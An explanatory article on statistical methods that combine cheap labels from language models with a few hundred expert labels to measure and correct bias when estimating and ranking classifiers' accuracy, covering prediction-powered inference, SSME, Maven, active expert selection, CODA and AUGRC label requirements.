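Cheap labels can favour one classifier over another, and buying more of them does not remove the bias. With a few hundred expert labels, an evaluator can measure and correct this bias. The evaluator can also use expert labels to guide a statistical model of all the classifiers' outputs, or collect them only for the examples that will decide the ranking.

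### Correcting the cheap labels

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 posts, and experts label another 400 chosen at random from the same source. The language model labels those 400 as well. For each classifier, the evaluator then calculates

corrected accuracy = cheap-label accuracy on the 10,000 posts + (expert-label accuracy on the 400 − cheap-label accuracy on the 400)

The part in brackets estimates the error in the cheap score. For two invented classifiers, S and T:

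| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels, 10,000 posts | 86% | 82% |
| Cheap labels, 400 posts | 85% | 83% |
| Expert labels, 400 posts | 80% | 84% |
| Correction | −5 | +1 |
| Corrected accuracy | 81% | 83% |

Suppose the language model's labels put S four points ahead of T. The classifiers disagree on 80 of the 400 posts that experts labelled, and the experts side with T on 48 of them and with S on 32. The language model agrees with the experts on 30 of the 32 posts where they side with S, but on only 34 of the 48 where they side with T, so it is biased towards S. Correcting for this bias puts T two points ahead.

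Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *No Free Lunch*). It is right on average however bad the cheap labels are, provided the experts label a random sample of the same kind of post. But it can be noisy. In the example, the standard error of the gap between S and T is 2.0 points after the correction, barely lower than the 2.2 points with the expert labels alone.

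A later version, called PPI++, gives the cheap labels a weight λ:

corrected accuracy = expert-label accuracy on the 400 + λ × (cheap-label accuracy on the 10,000 − cheap-label accuracy on the 400)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the cheap labels. The best λ for estimating the gap between S and T is about .58. With that value, T leads by 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is about as precise as an estimate from 620 expert labels alone.

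### How the gain depends on the cheap labels

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive a rule for how many human labels the correction saves when comparing two systems. They study machine translation, where both people and software can score each translation. Let r be the correlation, across examples, between the difference in the two systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. If unlabelled examples are plentiful, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r².

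For classifiers with yes-or-no labels, r has a direct meaning. Where the two classifiers agree, both differences are zero. Where they disagree, the differences match if the cheap label is right and have opposite signs if it is wrong. So if the cheap labels are right on a share q of the disputed examples, and the classifiers are about equally accurate, r is roughly 2q − 1:

| Cheap labels correct on disputed examples | r | Expert labels saved |
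|---|---|---|
| 55% | .10 | 1% |
| 60% | .20 | 4% |
| 70% | .40 | 16% |
| 80% | .60 | 36% |
| 90% | .80 | 64% |

Cheap labels that seem accurate can therefore do little to reduce the number of expert labels needed. A language model might label 95% of all posts correctly but only 70% of the posts on which two good classifiers disagree, which tend to be harder. Gao and colleagues also point out that the sign of r doesn't matter, because the evaluator can give a negative weight to labels that are usually wrong.

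In theory the weighted version is never worse than using the expert labels alone, because λ can be zero. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few expert labels, which can make the weighted version worse. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, it is better exactly when r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. With 27 labels, r has to be above .20.

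Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the score also introduces some bias and can make confidence intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to estimate λ on one half of the expert sample, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or about .29 with 27 labels. Comparing two classifiers that agree on most examples probably requires an expert sample several times larger than these formulas suggest, because only the expert labels on disputed examples measure how good the cheap labels are there.

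*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels to collect. If the cheap labels are uninformative, the formulas give the same number as for a study that uses only expert labels. An evaluator who plans as if cheap labels were expert labels will collect too few expert labels.

### Tests of the corrected rankings

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the correction improves rankings as well as scores. The researchers first ranked five image classifiers of different sizes on ImageNet. They estimated each classifier's accuracy from its own confidence, rather than from cheap labels, and corrected the estimate with a small labelled sample. The corrected estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more expert labels without the correction, and the resulting ranking correlated much better with the true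 one than a ranking from the labelled sample alone.

Boyeau and colleagues counted two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlapped. Part of the improvement therefore comes from narrower intervals that break more ties, rather than from putting more pairs in the right order.

They ranked two other kinds of system in the same way:

| What they ranked | Source of cheap judgments | Gain in effective number of expert labels |
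|---|---|---|
| 5 image classifiers | Each classifier's own confidence | About 50% |
| 7 models that predict how mutations affect a protein | Another protein model | About 50% |
| 20 language models, from people's choices between two answers | GPT-4o mini | 20–25% |

On the proteins, the ranking with 1,000 labels was about five times closer to the true ranking, by their measure. The original formula, with λ fixed at 1, did worse there than the expert labels alone. With 500 labels, the version that estimates λ was never worse, and even a mediocre protein model as labeller increased the effective sample size by 10%. This is consistent with Mani and colleagues, since 500 labels are enough to estimate λ fairly well.

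### Fitting one model to labelled and unlabelled examples

The correction treats each classifier or pair separately. Shanmugam and colleagues instead fit one model to the scores of all the classifiers together. Their method, semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), works as follows for two categories:

1. Convert each classifier's probability p for an example to ln[p/(1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit. With four classifiers, each example becomes a point in four dimensions.
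2. Give each unlabelled example a starting label, drawn at random according to the classifiers' average probability. The expert-labelled examples keep their true labels throughout.
3. Estimate how the points of each category are spread, by placing a small bell curve on every point and weighting it by the probability that the example belongs to that category.
4. Use these two distributions, and the share of positives, to update the probability that each unlabelled example is positive. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
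5. Draw a label for each unlabelled example from its final probability, score every classifier, and repeat with new draws. The average is the estimate.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble the Dawid–Skene method, but they use the classifiers' full scores and do not assume conditional independence. The last step is a form of score and combine.

Shanmugam and colleagues' mathematical analysis explains why a few expert labels can help so much in a simplified case, where the scores in each category follow independent bell curves. The unlabelled examples show where the two groups of points lie, so the expert labels only have to determine which group is positive. The probability of getting this wrong falls exponentially with the number of expert labels. Without any labels, identifying the positive group requires assuming that most classifiers are better than chance.

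They tested SSME on five two-category tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and flagging toxic comments. With 20 expert labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its error in estimating the classifiers' scores was 5.1 times lower than with the 20 labels alone, averaged over tasks and metrics. The abstract also reports that SSME's error was 2.4 times lower than the next best method's, but the main text gives 2.4 as that method's improvement over the labels alone. If the main text is right, SSME's error was about 2.1 times lower than the next best method's.

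The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Metric | SSME | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Calibration error | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| AUC | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.5 | 10.2 |

The advantage on the last two metrics is small. It also shrinks as the number of expert labels grows, from 5.6 times better than using the labels alone at 20 labels to 3.0 times at 50 and 1.6 times at 100. For classifiers built from language models, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.3 for the next best method.

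An average error of 1.5 points can still produce a wrong ranking. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, SSME would put two classifiers in the wrong order about 3% of the time when their true accuracies differ by five points, and about 23% of the time when they differ by two. The ranking may be more reliable than this, because all the classifiers are scored on the same drawn labels and some of the errors will cancel.

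SSME may also be less reliable if several classifiers share their mistakes. The fit gives unlabelled and expert-labelled examples equal weight, so 1,000 unlabelled examples can outweigh 20 expert-labelled ones. If most of the classifiers are near-copies of each other, the two groups of points may reflect the copies' answers more than the true categories. SSME also needs labelled and unlabelled examples from the same source, and its method for estimating the distributions works poorly with many classifiers or categories.

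Corbett-Davies and colleagues use Maven at Meta, a hierarchical Bayesian model for tasks with two categories. In this type of model, related unknown quantities share a common distribution, so each can be estimated from less data. Maven uses only the order of a classifier's scores, not their values, so it works even if the scores are unusually distributed. It can also fill in the missing expert labels, which lets the evaluator calculate many different metrics.

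Maven's estimate of one working model's score was as precise as the estimate from expert labels alone and could not be distinguished from it, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues spent 42% less on labelling. Because this result covers only one model, it is only indirect evidence about rankings.

### Choosing which examples go to the experts

So far the experts have labelled a random sample. When two classifiers are compared on accuracy, most of that work is wasted on examples where they agree. S and T disagree on 20% of posts. If the experts labelled 400 disputed posts instead of 400 random ones, the standard error of the accuracy gap would fall from 2.2 points to about 1.0, without any cheap labels. A random sample would need about 2,000 expert labels to match that.

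*["You" Is Not Toxic]* (2026), which is about toxic comments online, gives the best rule for spending a limited expert budget. If an example has weight b in the quantity of interest, a probability p of being positive and a labelling cost c, its chance of going to an expert should be proportional to

√[b² × p(1 − p) / c]

For the accuracy gap between two classifiers, b is zero wherever they agree. Among the disputed examples, one with p = .5 should be about 2.3 times as likely to go to an expert as one with p = .95. The evaluator divides each expert correction by the example's chance of selection, so an example with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, unless the model is completely certain of a wrong label and the example has no chance of selection. Every disputed example should therefore have some minimum chance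 of selection.

Another common approach is to collect several cheap labels per example and send the examples whose labels disagree to experts. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* (ICML 2026) describes why this is difficult to time, because consulting experts too late lets wrong labels through and consulting them too early wastes their time.

A classifier's accuracy on the expert-labelled items alone can differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose three workers label 1,000 posts and are unanimous on 800, and experts label the other 200. A classifier that is right on 90% of the unanimous posts and 60% of the expert-labelled ones is 84% accurate overall. The ICML paper therefore proposes an estimator that combines crowd and expert labels and, under mild conditions, converges on the true value as the data grow.

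Sending experts only the examples that labellers disagree on works only if unanimous labels are nearly always right. *SynthAVE* (2026), a set of machine-labelled shopping data, offers some evidence for this. It reports that a check of 100 examples with unanimous labels led to no corrections, and it attributes the remaining errors, an estimated 2.1% of labels, to examples with mixed agreement. After so small a check, the true error rate among unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%. It could be much higher where all the labellers share a misconception, so an evaluator should send experts some unanimous examples too.

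The method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the examples an AI model is least certain about, and is meant to keep the share of wrong labels in the full set below a chosen limit. If fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, the errors cannot reverse a measured lead of more than two percentage points in accuracy.

Expert labels can also help an evaluator decide whether to trust a cheap labeller. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a language model's scores for texts correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of the texts and has humans score the subset on which the model's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The correlation measures included Spearman's rho and Kendall's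 tau, but the paper applied them to scores for individual texts, not to rankings of classifiers.

### Finding the best classifier with CODA

If the evaluator only wants the best classifier, experts can concentrate on examples that separate the leading candidates. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, developed a method for this called CODA:

1. Add up the classifiers' probabilities for each unlabelled example and take the highest total as a provisional consensus label.
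2. Compare each classifier with the consensus to estimate how often it gives each answer for each true category. Blend this with a default assumption that it is right half the time in every category, and treat the result as weak evidence.
3. From these estimates and their uncertainty, calculate the probability that each classifier is the most accurate.
4. For each unlabelled example, work out how these probabilities would change under every label an expert might give. Send the expert the example that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.
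5. Update every classifier's estimated rates for the true category, then return to step 3.

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when all the candidate classifiers are equally likely to be best. With two candidates at 50% each, it is 1 bit. If either label for a disputed example would move the probabilities to 70% and 30%, labelling that example would reduce the entropy to 0.88 bits, a gain of 0.12 bits. Labelling an example on which both classifiers give the same answer would usually gain almost nothing.

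Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 classifiers in total. CODA found a classifier within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 expert labels on more than half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80%. They report that it reduced the number of labels needed by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

Their main measure was regret, the accuracy lost by using the chosen classifier instead of the best one. CODA had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks. The table gives the average regret over those labels, in percentage points, for some of its successes and failures:

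| Task | CODA | Random examples | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos (classifiers adapted from paintings) | 0.02 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Identifying animals in wildlife photos | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Detecting tumours in tissue images | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 22.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

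(The last column includes random choice, and nobody could know in advance which method would be best.)

Kay and colleagues attribute CODA's two worst failures to categories of unequal size combined with biased classifiers. CODA assumed that the categories were more balanced than they were. On the grammar task, it ended up choosing a classifier that gave the same answer every time. On the toxic comments, it at first underrated the most accurate classifier, which was right on 98% of the common category but only 54% of the rare one. An evaluator who cares about finding toxic comments might not want that classifier, but CODA is designed only to find the most accurate one.

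These methods estimate different things, and their main results measure success differently:

| Source | What the method estimates | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Boyeau and colleagues | Each model's score | Error, effective number of labels, rank correlation |
| Gao and colleagues | The gap between two systems | Share of human labels saved |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | Each classifier's score | Average error of the scores |
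| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Each model's score | Precision and labelling cost |
| Kay and colleagues | The most accurate classifier | Accuracy lost by a wrong choice |

None of these methods aims directly at the full ranking, although an evaluator can sort the estimated scores. Only Boyeau and colleagues report a rank correlation among their main results. CODA is the least suitable for ranking every candidate because it stops gathering information about classifiers that are clearly not the best.

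### How many labels it takes to be certain

Some comparisons need many expert labels however cleverly the evaluator chooses the examples. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied selective prediction, in which a classifier handles the examples it is most confident about and leaves the rest to people. The metric, AUGRC, gives more weight to high-confidence errors.

Suppose two classifiers both call the same two posts harmless, but the first is more confident about post 1 and the second about post 2. Their accuracy is equal whatever the true labels are. But the second classifier has the better AUGRC if only post 1 breaks the rules, and the first has the better AUGRC if only post 2 does. To compare classifiers by AUGRC, the evaluator therefore needs expert labels even where the classifiers agree.

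Kuboyama ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets, each among four or eight classifiers. On average, at least two classifiers disagreed on about 21% of the examples. Labels for those examples were always enough to determine which classifier was the most accurate, but never which had the best AUGRC. To be certain which had the best AUGRC, an evaluator would need labels for at least 56–57% of the examples on average, even when choosing them with hindsight. In ten comparisons of confidence measures for image classifiers, a practical selection rule without hindsight needed 68–91% of the 10,000 labels.

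These figures are high partly because Kuboyama requires certainty that the winner would stay the same whatever the remaining labels are. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error could use far fewer labels. Correcting with expert labels on a random sample still works for AUGRC, but having experts label only disputed examples does not.

Kuboyama also gives a minimum number of labels needed to be certain which classifier is best. An evaluator can calculate it before buying any labels, from the classifiers' answers and confidence rankings alone. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, this minimum was more than 20% of the examples. Accepting any classifier within .005 of the best AUGRC reduced that number only from 96 to 86.
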